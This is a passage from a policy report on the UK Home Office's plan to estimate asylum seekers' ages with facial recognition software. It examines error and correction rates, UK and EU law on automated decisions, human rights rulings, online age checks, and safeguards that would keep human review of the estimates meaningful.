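children still misclassified = wrong decisions × (1 − share corrected)

Suppose officers wrongly class 100 children as adults, and later assessments correct half of these decisions. The other 50 children never get the protection they are owed. If software reduces the wrong decisions to 80 but the share corrected falls to 35%, later assessments correct 28, and 52 children go without protection despite the better first decisions.

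These numbers are invented. How far the correction rate can fall before it cancels out the improvement depends on how well correction worked beforehand.

| Share corrected without software | Still misclassified, out of 100 wrong decisions | Share that must be corrected to match this with 80 wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 0% |
| 50% | 50 | 37.5% |
| 80% | 20 | 75% |

The share of mistakes that reassessments catch is unknown. If it is small, better first decisions help even if all correction stops, but if reassessments catch most mistakes, a fall of more than five percentage points in the correction rate is enough to leave more children misclassified, despite the better first decisions.

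The correction rate could also fall even if nobody were discouraged from challenging a decision. Software may mainly prevent obvious mistakes, which councils would have corrected anyway. If all 20 prevented mistakes were of this kind, councils would correct 30 of the remaining 80, or 37.5%, and 50 children would still be misclassified. The software would spare 20 children weeks among adults, but it would not help those whose cases nobody reopens.

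Delay also matters. If each of 50 corrections takes 30 days, those children spend a total of 1,500 days classed as adults. If there are 80 wrong decisions and half are still corrected, only 40 children get a correction. But if each correction takes 60 days because councils and courts spend longer arguing about the estimate, the total rises to 2,400 days.

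## What the law requires when software informs the decision

UK data protection law gives people extra rights when a significant decision about them is automated. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. If an officer signs whatever the software suggests, the decision may therefore still count as automated. Equality law, human rights law and the general law on public decisions apply regardless of how much the officer contributed.

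### What counts as meaningful involvement

The Act rewrote part of the UK GDPR, the data protection law that the UK kept when it left the EU. The old Article 22 banned solely automated decisions with serious effects, with a few exceptions. The Act replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which Erskine-Fox describes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* as more permissive and based on safeguards. The new articles have been fully in force since 5 February 2026 and do not cover earlier decisions, but they would cover any that officers made with the software in 2027.

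The protections in the new articles apply only to "significant" decisions, meaning those with a legal or similarly serious effect. An initial age decision qualifies because it affects whether a council must care for the person and which detention rules apply.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, describes the human reviewer's role in draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should consider the relevant data and review the decision before it takes effect. They should also have the authority to change the result and enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks. This applies to every decision, so checking a sample is not enough.

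The border process would probably pass this test if it worked as the Home Office describes, because either officer could refuse to class someone as an adult. The weak point is training, because an officer can weigh an estimate of 22 properly only if they know how often the software gives that estimate to 17-year-olds in similar photographs. In its guide, the Home Office promises a "properly trained immigration officer" but describes no training on the software.

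Calling a tool advisory does not prove that people use it that way. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*, many employers told the ICO that their recruitment software only supported decisions, but the regulator often found no meaningful human involvement. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), an earlier ICO post warned that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs. Frequent agreement proves little by itself, since officers and software would agree that most 35-year-olds are adults. The officers' records of how they reached their decisions would be better evidence of a genuine assessment.

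Anyone applying the test must also consider how far the decision depended on profiling, the use of automated processing to evaluate something about a person. The legal definition gives examples such as health and behaviour but does not mention age. The list is not exhaustive, so an age estimate may well count as profiling. The ICO is concerned that reviewers find profiling hard to explain or challenge, and it urges particular care with children's data.

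Ministers can change what counts as meaningful involvement by regulation, with Parliament's approval. For example, they could provide that a face-to-face meeting always counts, however closely the officer followed the software's estimate.

The regulator's position is not final either. The ICO (2026) consulted on its draft until 29 May. Regulations in force since 12 May require it to write a code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) reported that the ICO was still preparing the code in August.

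### The four rights, and who would get them

Someone subject to a significant automated decision has four rights under Article 22C. The middle column of the table summarises the ICO's draft guidance, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), and the last column gives examples for an age case.

| Right | What the ICO expects | Possible use in an age case |
|---|---|---|
| To be told about the decision | An explanation specific to the person, including the factors that contributed | Learning the estimated age and how much it counted |
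| To make representations | A chance to give their view and supply missing information | Pointing out that the photograph was dark, or sending a school record |
| To obtain human intervention | A review by a trained person who has all the original data and can change the result | Getting another officer to consider the new evidence |
| To contest the decision | A clear process, explained when the person gets the decision | Asking the Home Office to reverse the decision |

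These rights would help a child whom officers have classed as an adult, since there is no right of appeal against an initial age decision. But they apply only if the decision was solely automated. If officers consider the estimate properly, the child has none of the four rights under these articles, even if the estimate changed the result.

Even a child who had these rights might find them too slow. The ICO's draft allows up to a month to respond to a request, and two more months if the request is complex. Under the France scheme, people could have seven days to respond to notice of removal, and Articles 22A to 22D do not suspend removal while a request is pending. A successful request would lead only to another decision by the Home Office, not to a court's finding on the person's age.

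People can still ask for their personal data when a human made the decision, and the request might reveal the photograph and the estimate. The Home Office can withhold data if releasing it would be likely to prejudice immigration control, but it must justify doing so in each case.

Slightly different rules apply when police or other authorities process data for law enforcement, for instance after arresting someone on suspicion of piloting a small boat. An authority can then withhold the four safeguards for reasons such as protecting a criminal investigation. If it does, it must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement.

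Parliament kept tighter limits on automated decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as ethnic origin. According to POST, facial age estimation generally does not involve such data because it does not identify anyone. That could change if officials set a different cut-off age for each ethnic group to correct for the software's bias, because they would then need data on ethnicity.

### When the estimate is itself the decision

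A ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) provides another way to argue that an age decision is automated. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score but kept the weighting of its components secret, and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

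The court held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score, if the bank "draws strongly" on that score. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency could avoid the rules by treating its score as a preparatory step. The applicant would also struggle to get an explanation, because the bank generally does not know how the agency calculated the score.

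The Home Office's account of its software resembles SCHUFA's defence, since both describe an output that someone else uses to decide. However, the ruling depends on how strongly people rely on the output in practice. In the earlier invented example, where two officers see the same estimate, both officers wrongly class about 6% of children with a high estimate as adults, compared with 0.16% of other children. A high estimate makes this mistake 36 times as likely, but officers still reject most of the high estimates for children. A court would also look at how officers treated adults with high estimates, which would raise the overall rate of agreement with the software. Even so, software could cause many mistakes without playing the "determining role" that the score played in SCHUFA.

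The ruling came after the Brexit transition period ended, so UK courts do not have to follow it, but *Interpretation of assimilated law* allows them to take it into account. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* considers the ruling highly persuasive and says a UK court should take a similar approach. It was written before Parliament replaced Article 22, when a draft of the new wording was already available.

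That wording allows both views. A court could treat the estimate as the decision, in which case no human made it, or treat the officer's conclusion as the decision, in which case it must ask whether the officer's involvement was meaningful. The ICO's draft gives the first view some support because it defines a decision broadly enough to include a conclusion that may influence what others do. The estimate would still need to have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person.

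### What an explanation would have to contain

The CJEU ruled on how automated decisions must be explained in a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit assessment company. A mobile phone operator had relied on the company's automated assessment to refuse a customer a contract costing €10 a month. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must explain the procedure it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, but it may help to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

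If a company says an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person can see. National law cannot simply exclude trade secrets from the right of access.

This kind of explanation is harder to give for a face than for a credit score. A credit agency can tell someone that paying off a debt would have improved their score, but a neural network that estimates age does not calculate a separate number of years for each wrinkle. A useful explanation of an age estimate might include the photograph, the software version, any cut-off age and the usual error for similar people in similar photographs. Running the software on a second photograph of the same person could show how much the estimate depends on the picture.

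As with SCHUFA, UK courts may consider the judgment but need not follow it. The Home Office could also argue that the judgment is irrelevant when an officer makes the decision, because it concerns automated decisions.

### Whether "assistive" software escapes the rules

Jha argues that describing the tool as merely "assistive" exempts it from most of the rules designed for high-risk AI. In the UK, the bigger problem is that few such rules exist. According to POST, the technology is regulated by a mixture of data protection, human rights and equality law, not by a single statute. A fully automated tool would trigger the four rights in Article 22C, but no general AI law would apply to it.

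*Humans in the lead* (2026), by the London public-sector technology body LOTI and the law firm Shoosmiths, notes that systems outside the automated-decision rules will often still be subject to duties of human review and transparency. Ordinary administrative law also requires officers to use their own judgement. If they treated every age estimate above 21 as conclusive, a court could quash a decision on that ground without having to classify it as automated.

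Jha's argument works less well for the EU's AI Act, which imposes stricter duties on a category of high-risk uses. In migration, this category covers systems that "assist" authorities in examining asylum applications, including in assessing how reliable the evidence is. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, classification depends on a system's intended purpose, and human involvement does not prevent a system from being high-risk.

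Estimating age from a face is not automatically high-risk. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the draft guidelines exclude assigning an age from facial features, for instance for age assurance, from the high-risk entry on sorting people by biometric data. A website's age check would therefore fall outside that entry. The same software could still fall under the migration entry at a border, because officials would use it for a different purpose.

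It is less clear that every age check on arrival is part of examining an asylum application. The migration entry concerns whether applicants are eligible for asylum, while age often affects their housing and the procedure rather than the result. But age can also affect the result, and a claimed date of birth is evidence whose reliability officials have to judge. These are good reasons to treat AI age checks as high-risk, although no court has decided whether they are.

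A developer might also rely on an exception for systems with limited tasks. Slaughter and May's *A look at the Annex 1 and 3 EU AI Act guidelines* says these tasks include preparatory work and improving the result of a completed human activity. The Home Office's phrase "test their judgement" closely resembles the second. But Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* explains that the exception does not cover profiling or complex set-ups that materially influence high-risk decisions. The exception would be hard to apply to an estimate that could persuade an officer to class someone as an adult.

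The Act requires high-risk systems to have measures such as risk management, data quality checks and human oversight, including awareness of automation bias. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role. Unlike the UK's four rights, this right does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it could apply even if an officer had considered the estimate carefully.

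None of these duties applies yet to high-risk uses in migration. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July delayed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for migration systems as 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then have a grace period, but those intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, according to datalawgy's *Commission’s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. The guidelines are not binding, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

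The AI Act does not generally govern the Home Office's decisions in the UK, even though Cognitec is a German company. Whether it applies could be less clear at British border posts in France, Belgium and the Netherlands, because the Act can also cover users outside the EU if a system's output is used inside the EU.

### The EU's new rules on assessing age

The EU's Asylum Procedures Regulation, which has applied since 12 June 2026, sets out the steps to follow when officials doubt that someone is a child. Qualified professionals can carry out an assessment that draws on several disciplines and covers the person's psychological and social circumstances. They cannot base it solely on physical appearance or demeanour, and they must treat available documents as genuine unless there is evidence that they are not.

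If doubts remain, the authorities may use a medical examination as a last resort, with consent. A refusal can create a presumption that the person is an adult, but the person can rebut it. If the examination is inconclusive, or gives a range that includes ages below 18, the authorities must assume that the person is a child.

The regulation does not mention facial age estimation. An assessment that relied only on the software would probably break the rule on appearance, but an estimate might be acceptable as part of a wider assessment. With the bell curve used earlier, a range that covers 95% of errors extends about six years either side of the estimate. If officials also applied the rule on medical age ranges to these estimates, they would presume that anyone with an estimated age below about 24 was a child.

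The EU rules do not bind the UK, where officers can still rely on appearance and demeanour alone. The difference is smaller for people who are obviously adults, because the EU procedure applies only when there is doubt about a person's age.

### Human rights rulings on age procedures

The European Court of Human Rights is separate from the EU, and its rulings carry more weight in the UK than the CJEU's recent ones. The Human Rights Act 1998 requires UK courts to take the Court's judgments into account, and makes it unlawful for public authorities to breach the rights in the European Convention on Human Rights.

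The court's main ruling on age procedures is *Darboe and Camara v Italy* (2022). Ousainou Darboe, a Gambian asylum seeker, said he was 17, but the Italian authorities housed him with adults for more than four months. They relied on an X-ray of his wrist and hand. The medical report did not state a margin of error, and nobody gave him a copy. The authorities issued no formal decision on his age that he could appeal, and he had no guardian or lawyer during the procedure.

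The court found that Italy had breached his right to respect for private life. It held that this right includes a presumption that an unaccompanied migrant who claims to be a child is one, and that authorities must provide procedural safeguards before rejecting the claim. The judgment suggests that officials should not classify someone as an adult based on an age estimate without telling them the estimate and its error range. This is an inference, because the case involved an X-ray rather than software, and the court considered several missing safeguards together.

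In *F.B. v Belgium* (2025), the court again found a breach, over bone tests on a young woman who said she was a child. It criticised the lack of informed consent and the use of invasive tests before officials had tried other ways to resolve their doubts. This reasoning applies less strongly to face software, because a photograph is much less invasive. But the order of steps still matters for the Home Office, because its officers would use a software estimate before a social worker had interviewed the young person.

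Neither judgment gives every claimant a right to a full assessment before any initial decision. The UK could point out that it gives claimants the benefit of the doubt, refers uncertain cases to councils and allows judicial review. The Supreme Court upheld the policy in *BF (Eritrea)* a year before *Darboe*, so it could not consider the later ruling.

The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child went further on legal help in *N.B.F. v Spain*, the 2018 case that Jha quotes. Spanish authorities had treated a young man as an adult after an X-ray. The committee said that states should appoint a free, qualified representative for anyone who claims to be a child, as soon as possible after they arrive. It called this an essential guarantee of their best interests and right to be heard. The UK usually makes its initial age decision before the young person has seen a lawyer, so it would fall short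 of this standard with or without software.

The committee's views do not bind UK courts. The UK has ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child but has not joined the complaints procedure that N.B.F. used. The views may still help a court interpret other duties, including the Home Office's statutory duty to consider children's welfare in its immigration work.

### The equality duty after *Bridges*

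The closest UK precedent on a public authority's duty to check face software for bias is a case about facial recognition. South Wales Police used cameras to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged this, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour on several grounds. The force had publicised the surveillance and put up notices, although POST describes it as covert.

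One of the grounds was the public sector equality duty, under which authorities must have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. The police had never tried to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. For commercial reasons, the supplier would not disclose its training data. The judges understood why, but held that the force still had to satisfy itself about bias, directly or through independent checks. Bridges won on this point without having to prove that the software was biased.

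The police also argued that nobody would act on a match until two people, including at least one police officer, had checked it. The court did not accept this as a substitute for investigating bias, partly because people also misidentify faces. The Home Office would face the same difficulty if it relied on its two-officer rule to address biased age estimates.

The Home Office has done more testing than South Wales Police had, and knows from its leaked report that errors differ between groups. It would now have to consider what those differences mean for the children whose ages officers doubt. It also needs evidence on the version of Cognitec's software it intends to use, because the pattern of errors across groups can differ greatly between two versions from the same company. The equality duty continues after launch, so tests done beforehand may not be enough once the software is updated.

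The equality duty concerns how an authority reaches its decisions, so it does not ban software with unequal error rates. The separate ban on indirect discrimination could prohibit such software if it put one group at a particular disadvantage and the Home Office could not show that using it was proportionate. Proportionality would depend partly on whether a less discriminatory product or cut-off age was available. The Equality Act has exceptions for immigration, including one that removes part of the equality duty for age and ethnic or national origins, but authorities must still consider the need to eliminate unlawful discrimination.

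### Impact assessments and the use of photographs

An authority must carry out a data protection impact assessment before processing personal data in a way that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights. The assessment must describe the processing, consider whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out measures to reduce the risks. If a high risk remains, the authority must consult the ICO before processing the data. Estimating the ages of people at a border who may be children almost certainly requires an assessment, because the consequences for them are serious.

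*Bridges* shows that writing an assessment is not enough. South Wales Police had written one, but they wrongly assumed that the surveillance did not interfere unlawfully with people's privacy, so they did not deal properly with the risks. An assessment of age estimation could fail similarly if it covered only the brief processing of a photograph, and not what happens to a child whom officers class as an adult. The law does not generally require authorities to publish these assessments, and campaigners are disputing the Home Office's refusal to do so.

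The photographs used to develop and test the software raise another legal issue. Human Rights Watch and other groups argue in their open letter that the Home Office and its suppliers could not lawfully have obtained consent to use asylum-seeking children's pictures for training. That may be right, but consent is only one of the legal grounds for using personal data. A public authority can also use personal data for a task in the public interest if the use is necessary and has a basis in law.

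The letter's objection would be stronger if it focused on the original purpose of the photographs. Data protection law restricts an authority's use of data for purposes incompatible with the one it collected the data for. Most of the images in the leaked Home Office test came from visa and residence permit records. The department would need to explain why people who supplied a photograph for a visa should expect officials to test age estimation software on it, or identify the legal provision that allowed the new use.

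## Age checks on websites and chatbots, and how people contest them

One of the Home Office's arguments for facial age estimation is that people already know it from online age checks. Users completed more than 69 million age checks on 32 pornography, social media and dating services between July and December 2025, according to the *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) by Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator. That was 23 times as many as in the previous six months. Ofcom uses "age assurance" for any technique that establishes or estimates a user's age, from a selfie to a passport.

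### How a service decides who is a child

Most services start by estimating the user's age from their face. On the pornography services that Ofcom examined, facial age estimation accounted for 68% of completed checks. The user takes a selfie, and most services also run liveness detection, which tests whether the camera is pointing at a real face rather than a photograph of someone older. Anyone whose estimated age is at or above the cut-off gets in.

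Just under two-thirds of the services that estimated age from faces set a cut-off above 18. These cut-offs ranged from 20 to 25, and 21 was the most common, although POST describes 25 as common. In the earlier worked example, a cut-off of 21 let through about 20 times as many 17-year-olds as a cut-off of 25. Four of the five social media services that put adult content behind a face check had no margin above 18.

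Other services infer age from behaviour. They ask for a date of birth, then use a model to look for signs in the account and its activity that the user is a child. This requires no photograph, but a child has to use the service for a while before the model has data to analyse. Four of the nine social media services in the sample relied on age inference as their first layer. Ofcom compared the number of users each service protected as children with its own estimate of how many children used the service, and some services' figures were consistently lower. Ofcom's estimates included people who were not logged in, which may explain part of the gap, but Ofcom concluded that some services may have missed a significant proportion of their child users. It did not name these services or publish the size of the gap.

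Documents are usually the fallback. In photo ID matching, software compares the picture on a passport or driving licence with a live image of the user. Services may also accept a credit card check or confirmation from a bank or mobile phone company. Services in the sample offered three methods on average.

### The "highly effective" standard

Since January 2025, the Online Safety Act 2023 has required pornography sites to use "highly effective" age assurance to keep out under-18s. Since July 2025, it has required the same of social media and similar services that children are likely to use, if they allow pornography or content about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

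Ofcom judges an age-check method by four criteria. Technical accuracy is how well the method works in laboratory tests, and robustness is how well it works in actual use. Reliability means that its results are reproducible and come from trustworthy evidence, and fairness means that it minimises bias. Ofcom's definitions set no limit on how often a method may mistake children for adults, so "highly effective" does not correspond to any particular error rate. Ofcom's *Age assurance duties under the Online Safety Act* lists facial age estimation among the methods that can meet the standard, and rules out just asking users their age.

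A lower age limit makes age checks harder. The UK plans to ban under-16s from ten of the biggest social media platforms from March 2027, according to Stanciuc's *UK social media ban* (2026). In *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16*, published on 29 October 2026, the regulator Ofcom accepted four methods: photo ID matching, bank checks, digital identity services and facial age estimation. Credit card and mobile phone checks did not qualify because they only prove that someone is 18 or over.

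Geist (2026), in *Ofcom Did the Work Canada Plans to Skip*, quotes Ofcom's conclusion that a face check for a minimum age of 16 would probably need a cut-off over 18. Many 16- and 17-year-olds would therefore fail the check for a service they are allowed to use, and would need photo ID. The same margin for a minimum age of 18 would mean a cut-off above 20. The government was due to decide by the end of the year which checks to require.

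### Australia's first months

Australia has had a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts since 10 December 2025. Platforms must take "reasonable steps" to keep younger children from having accounts, and courts can impose penalties of up to A$49.5 million. By mid-December, platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, according to *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a progress report by eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. The number of children affected is smaller because many had several accounts.

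eSafety also surveyed 898 parents of children aged 8 to 15. The share whose child had an account fell from 49.7% to 31.3%. However, of the children who previously had accounts on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat or TikTok, between 64% and 69% still had them, depending on the platform. Two-thirds of the parents whose child had kept an account said the platform had not yet asked the child to prove their age. Much of the early failure therefore came from checks that never took place, and better age estimation software would not have prevented it.

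Some platforms relied on age inference here too. *Letter from Oliver Griffiths to Ollie Ilott* (2026), written for Ofcom, said the evidence did not yet show that age-inference models could support an effective ban for under-16s. eSafety was investigating five platforms, and MLex's *Australian social-media ban shows modest effect, age checks weak, report says* (2026) reported on 31 July that its investigations were continuing.

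### A game platform and a chatbot

Roblox, an online game platform popular with children, began requiring age checks for chat worldwide in January 2026. Players take a face check or, if they are old enough, show an identity document. Roblox then sorts them into six age bands, from under 9 to 21 and over, and mostly limits chat to people of similar ages. A player can correct a wrong result with a document or through a parent's linked account. Two months after the requirement began, Ofcom (2026) gave Roblox and five other services until the end of April to explain what they were doing to enforce their minimum ages.

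Errors in either direction can be dangerous on a platform like this. A 12-year-old estimated to be 16 may end up chatting with much older teenagers, and an adult estimated to be 14 may gain access to children. The second error is similar to placing an adult in a children's home.

Chatbots are a newer problem for age checks. Eight in ten UK children now use them, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). OpenAI introduced age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. Its model uses signals such as the user's stated age, how long the account has existed and the times of day it is active. If the result is uncertain, ChatGPT applies its settings for under-18s. An adult can lift them by taking a selfie or showing identity documents to Persona, an outside company. OpenAI's launch announcement did not include an error rate.

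### An adult treated as a child

Suppose a 22-year-old joins a dating app with a cut-off age of 21, and the software estimates their age at 19. The app refuses entry and tells the user, who knows immediately that something has gone wrong. On three of the four dating services Ofcom examined, most users saw only the face check at first but could appeal with photo ID. The 22-year-old photographs a driving licence and takes another selfie. If the two faces match and the licence is genuine, the app lets them in, possibly without any human review.

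Fifteen of the 32 services told Ofcom that users could appeal through customer support or manual review. Another 15 offered a different age-check method instead, and two only let users repeat the method that had just failed. Ofcom concluded that many services have no appeal process, so it presumably does not count a second method as an appeal. It tells services to act promptly when they have restricted someone by mistake, but its findings on appeals do not include a typical waiting time.

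They include no reversal rate either. Only six services gave Ofcom any data on how many appeals succeeded. On average, 57.8% of the users who completed a check got a result of 18 or over, or above the service's cut-off. The other 42.2% includes both children and adults who looked too young, and some of those adults will have passed a second check, so it is not an error rate. In Australia, eSafety received some complaints that platforms were blocking people aged 16 or over, but it saw no sign of a widespread problem and gave no count.

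Adults who do not want to show a document can use sites without age checks, and many seem to. Ofcom found that traffic to pornography sites fell sharply after they introduced checks, while ten of the 17 sites it tracked that had no checks gained visitors. This undermines the law, since children can find the same sites, but it also means that an adult wrongly judged to be underage can usually use another site.

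### A child treated as an adult

The opposite mistake, judging a child to be old enough, is much easier to miss. eSafety illustrates it with Jo, an invented 15-year-old who has given a platform their correct age. When the Australian law takes effect, the platform tells Jo that users must be at least 16 but offers an age check. Jo tries facial age estimation, gets a result of 16 or over and keeps the account. Jo gets no notice of an error, because nobody has detected one, and has no reason to appeal.

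A few weeks later Jo's father reports the account. The platform agrees Jo may be under 16 and asks for another check. Jo chooses the face check again and passes. At this point eSafety expects platforms to require a stronger method, such as a bank or identity check, but it found that some let users repeat the same check every time. In another of its examples, a mother reports her 14-year-old's account, but gives up when the platform asks her for a lawyer's letter to prove she is the parent, and the child keeps the account.

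Some platforms also allowed ten or more attempts at a check, although eSafety puts good practice at no more than five. Suppose a 15-year-old has a 20% chance of passing each time, and the attempts are independent. The chance of passing at least once in *n* attempts is:

1 − 0.8ⁿ

That gives 67% after five attempts and 89% after ten. The true increase would be smaller, because real attempts use the same face and so are not independent. But estimates change with lighting and expression, and a determined teenager can vary both.

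Published figures on how often age checks mistake children for adults are patchy. Orrick's *The UK's Under-16 Social Media Ban* (2026), a law firm's briefing, cites trial data in which 25% to 73% of children in age groups under 16 were wrongly classed as adults, defined as 16 or over. This range is hard to interpret without the ages and cut-offs behind each figure.

Dating services told Ofcom that, of the users who completed an age check, they later identified fewer than 0.04% as under 18. That figure counts only the children the services caught. Separate tracking data suggest that 12% of 15- to 17-year-olds who use the internet visited at least one of the three most popular dating apps in December 2025, the same share as in May, before most of the checks began. Those who visited spent an average of between one and four hours on an app that month, so some probably got past the check. However,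 the December sample had only 118 teenagers, and some may have reached only the sign-up page. Ofcom thought the services' low figure could mean that they rarely detect children who get in. The overturn rate for age decisions at the border also counts only the errors that somebody caught.

### Why online practice transfers poorly to the border

Both online and at the border, people are most likely to contest a wrong age result when it restricts them. An adult who is judged to be a child on an adult website can usually prove their age with a passport, driving licence or bank card. A child who is judged to be an adult at the border usually can't, because their age is in dispute only when they have no reliable document.

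| | Adult treated as a child online | Child treated as an adult online | Child treated as an adult at the border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is likely to object | The user, immediately | A parent, if they find out | The young person, if they know how |
| Available proof | Usually a document or bank record | A document, if the platform asks for one | Often none |
| Next step | Second method or appeal | Another check, if someone reports the account | Request to a council for a reassessment |
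| Human reviewer | On some services | On some services | Social workers, if the council takes the case |
| Time | No figures in Ofcom's findings on appeals | No typical time in eSafety's report | Hours to several weeks, plus any wait for help |

The Home Office could copy a website's high cut-off, but it has no equally quick second way to check the age of someone without papers. An asylum seeker also cannot avoid the result by going elsewhere, as a website user can.

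Treating a child as an adult can do serious harm online too, for instance by exposing them to pornography or to adults looking for children. But a mistake online does not usually take away a child's home or school. Jo also has a father who can report the account, while an unaccompanied child has no parent present to tell officials about their mistake.

Regulators also judge online services by their systems. eSafety states that finding some under-16s on a platform is not enough to prove that it broke the law, because compliance depends on whether it had appropriate systems in place. This rule is workable for companies with millions of users, but a council owes its duty to each child, and being right on average does not fulfil that duty to a child whose age officials got wrong.

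The 69 million checks therefore show that companies can run this software at scale, but are weak evidence that anyone corrects its mistakes. The Home Office now publishes how many of its decisions that a person is an adult are reversed by later assessments. Ofcom could not report a comparable figure for the online services it examined.

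## Safeguards that would keep human review working

The Home Office, the children's charities and the human rights groups all oppose letting software decide someone's age on its own. They disagree about whether officers should see an estimate at all. In an answer to an MP on 15 July, published by UK Parliament (2026), the Home Office said it had made no final decisions on how it would display or weight the results. It could therefore still build most safeguards into the system before the planned launch in 2027.

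### Three positions

The Home Office wants to give officers an extra source of information, and its main safeguard is that officers control the decision. Norris told an MP in June that trained staff "will always make the final decision", according to Parallel Parliament's *Age Assurance* (2026). In the July answer, the government promised to publish guidance on how much weight officers should give the results.

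The Refugee and Migrant Children's Consortium would accept AI age estimates as advisory at most. It argues that a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old may look almost the same, and that illness, hunger and long journeys make appearance even less reliable. According to EIN, its conditions include independent validation, an assessment of the effect on children's rights, and transparent testing before any officer uses the software. The Consortium also says that an estimate should never be the "sole or determinative basis" for deciding that someone is an adult. That condition would be hard to enforce, because an officer who is unsure about a boy could let a high estimate decide the case and record only his beard and manner in the file.

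Human Rights Watch and its allies oppose any use of the technology. Human Rights Watch's *UK Plans AI Experiment on Children Seeking Asylum* (2025) called it "cruel and unconscionable" to test unproven technology on children's access to protection. A Foxglove press release (2026) included the claim that there is no safe and legal way to proceed. In their open letter, the groups argue that software can't judge faces aged by trauma unless developers train it on asylum-seeking children, which they consider unlawful. The Home Office's July answer addresses the legal objection, since Cognitec trained the core model on its own collection of millions of images, not on Home Office data. It leaves open whether the software can judge faces aged by trauma, because the department described a broad range of ages, ethnicities and genders in the collection but did not mention people aged by hardship.

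A successful trial could answer the objection that the technology is unproven, but not Bacciarelli's worry about precedent. She told Lighthouse Reports that the UK plan is a "world-first" that other European countries are likely to follow, and they might copy the software without copying any safeguards.

The British Association of Social Workers also opposes the plan. It warns of "major safeguarding mistakes" and says social workers are best placed to assess age (Winson, 2026, *Home Office unveils plans to implement Facial Age Estimation technology at border*). The Home Office replies that Merton-compliant assessments will continue, but a child whom two officers class as an adult gets one only if somebody takes the case to a council.

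### Limits on what an estimate can do

The strictest rule short of a ban would let officers use an estimate only to support a claim to be a child. A low estimate would stop two officers from classing someone as an adult and send the case to a council. The software would not display high estimates, so they could not make an unsure officer confident. This rule goes further than the consortium's condition and is easier to enforce.

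In the earlier worked example with a cut-off age of 18, the software gives 63% of 17-year-olds an estimate below 18. If its errors were independent of the officers' errors, the rule would catch 63 of every 100 cases in which officers were about to misclassify a 17-year-old. If the software overestimated their ages by two years on average, the rule would catch little more than a third. The real figure could be lower still, since people and software tend to misjudge some of the same faces.

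The rule would also send one in ten 22-year-olds to a council when officers had been ready to class them as adults. Its biggest political drawback is probably that it would not help the department stop "adults attempting to game the system", an aim WIRED quotes in *The UK Will Scan Asylum-Seekers’ Faces for Age Checks*.

If the Home Office does show officers high estimates, it could require both officers to record a view first, with their reasons and how sure they are. The experiments on computer advice suggest that this is weak protection by itself, but it would show when an estimate changed a decision. The software would have to withhold the estimate until both officers had saved their entries, because otherwise a busy officer could record a view after seeing it. Recording these views would add a few minutes to each case.

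The chief inspector made a similar recommendation in 2025, calling for standards for what officers record at each stage and audits to check them. The Home Office (2025) accepted the recommendation, gave March 2026 as the implementation date, and said its work on minimum quality standards was at an early stage.

### After an "adult" result

Automatic referral to a social worker would help children who never find a charity or a lawyer. It follows from the consortium's view that software must not replace social workers, though it would take up more of their time. In the nine months to March 2026, border officers judged about 1,900 people to be significantly over 18. Roughly half of the people classed as adults already get a second assessment, so referring all 1,900 would add about 950 assessments. That is an increase of about 30% on the 3,102 that councils completed or had under way in the same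 period. Many of the extra assessments could be the short kind that takes hours.

The Home Office could reduce the number by exempting people with very high estimates. On good photographs, Cognitec's 2025 version needed a cut-off age of 27 to keep errors on 17-year-olds below 1%, so an exemption starting at 30 would probably exempt few children. The exemption would still depend on the software, and the department would need to check it on photographs taken at the landing site.

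Adults could also exploit automatic referral to gain time. In its response to the inspection, the department noted that some people misrepresent their age, and that having no initial age decision might encourage them. Automatic referral would keep the initial decision but make it less final.

The Home Office currently sends a council the report of the initial age decision when the council notifies it of a dispute, which helps only after the council has heard about the case. The Home Office has also explored telling councils and accommodation providers which residents had claimed to be children. This could bring more cases to councils' attention, but it wouldn't oblige anyone to visit those residents.

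A ban on detention or removal until a social worker has reassessed the person would prevent the mistake that is hardest to reverse, which is sending a child to France. A British council cannot easily interview a child there or take them into care. The ban would slow removals and give adults an incentive to dispute their age at the last moment, but a deadline for the reassessment would limit both problems. People held under the France scheme spent an average of 54 days in detention, so a short assessment in the first week need not delay most removals if enough social workers are available.

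### What the young person and the next assessor see

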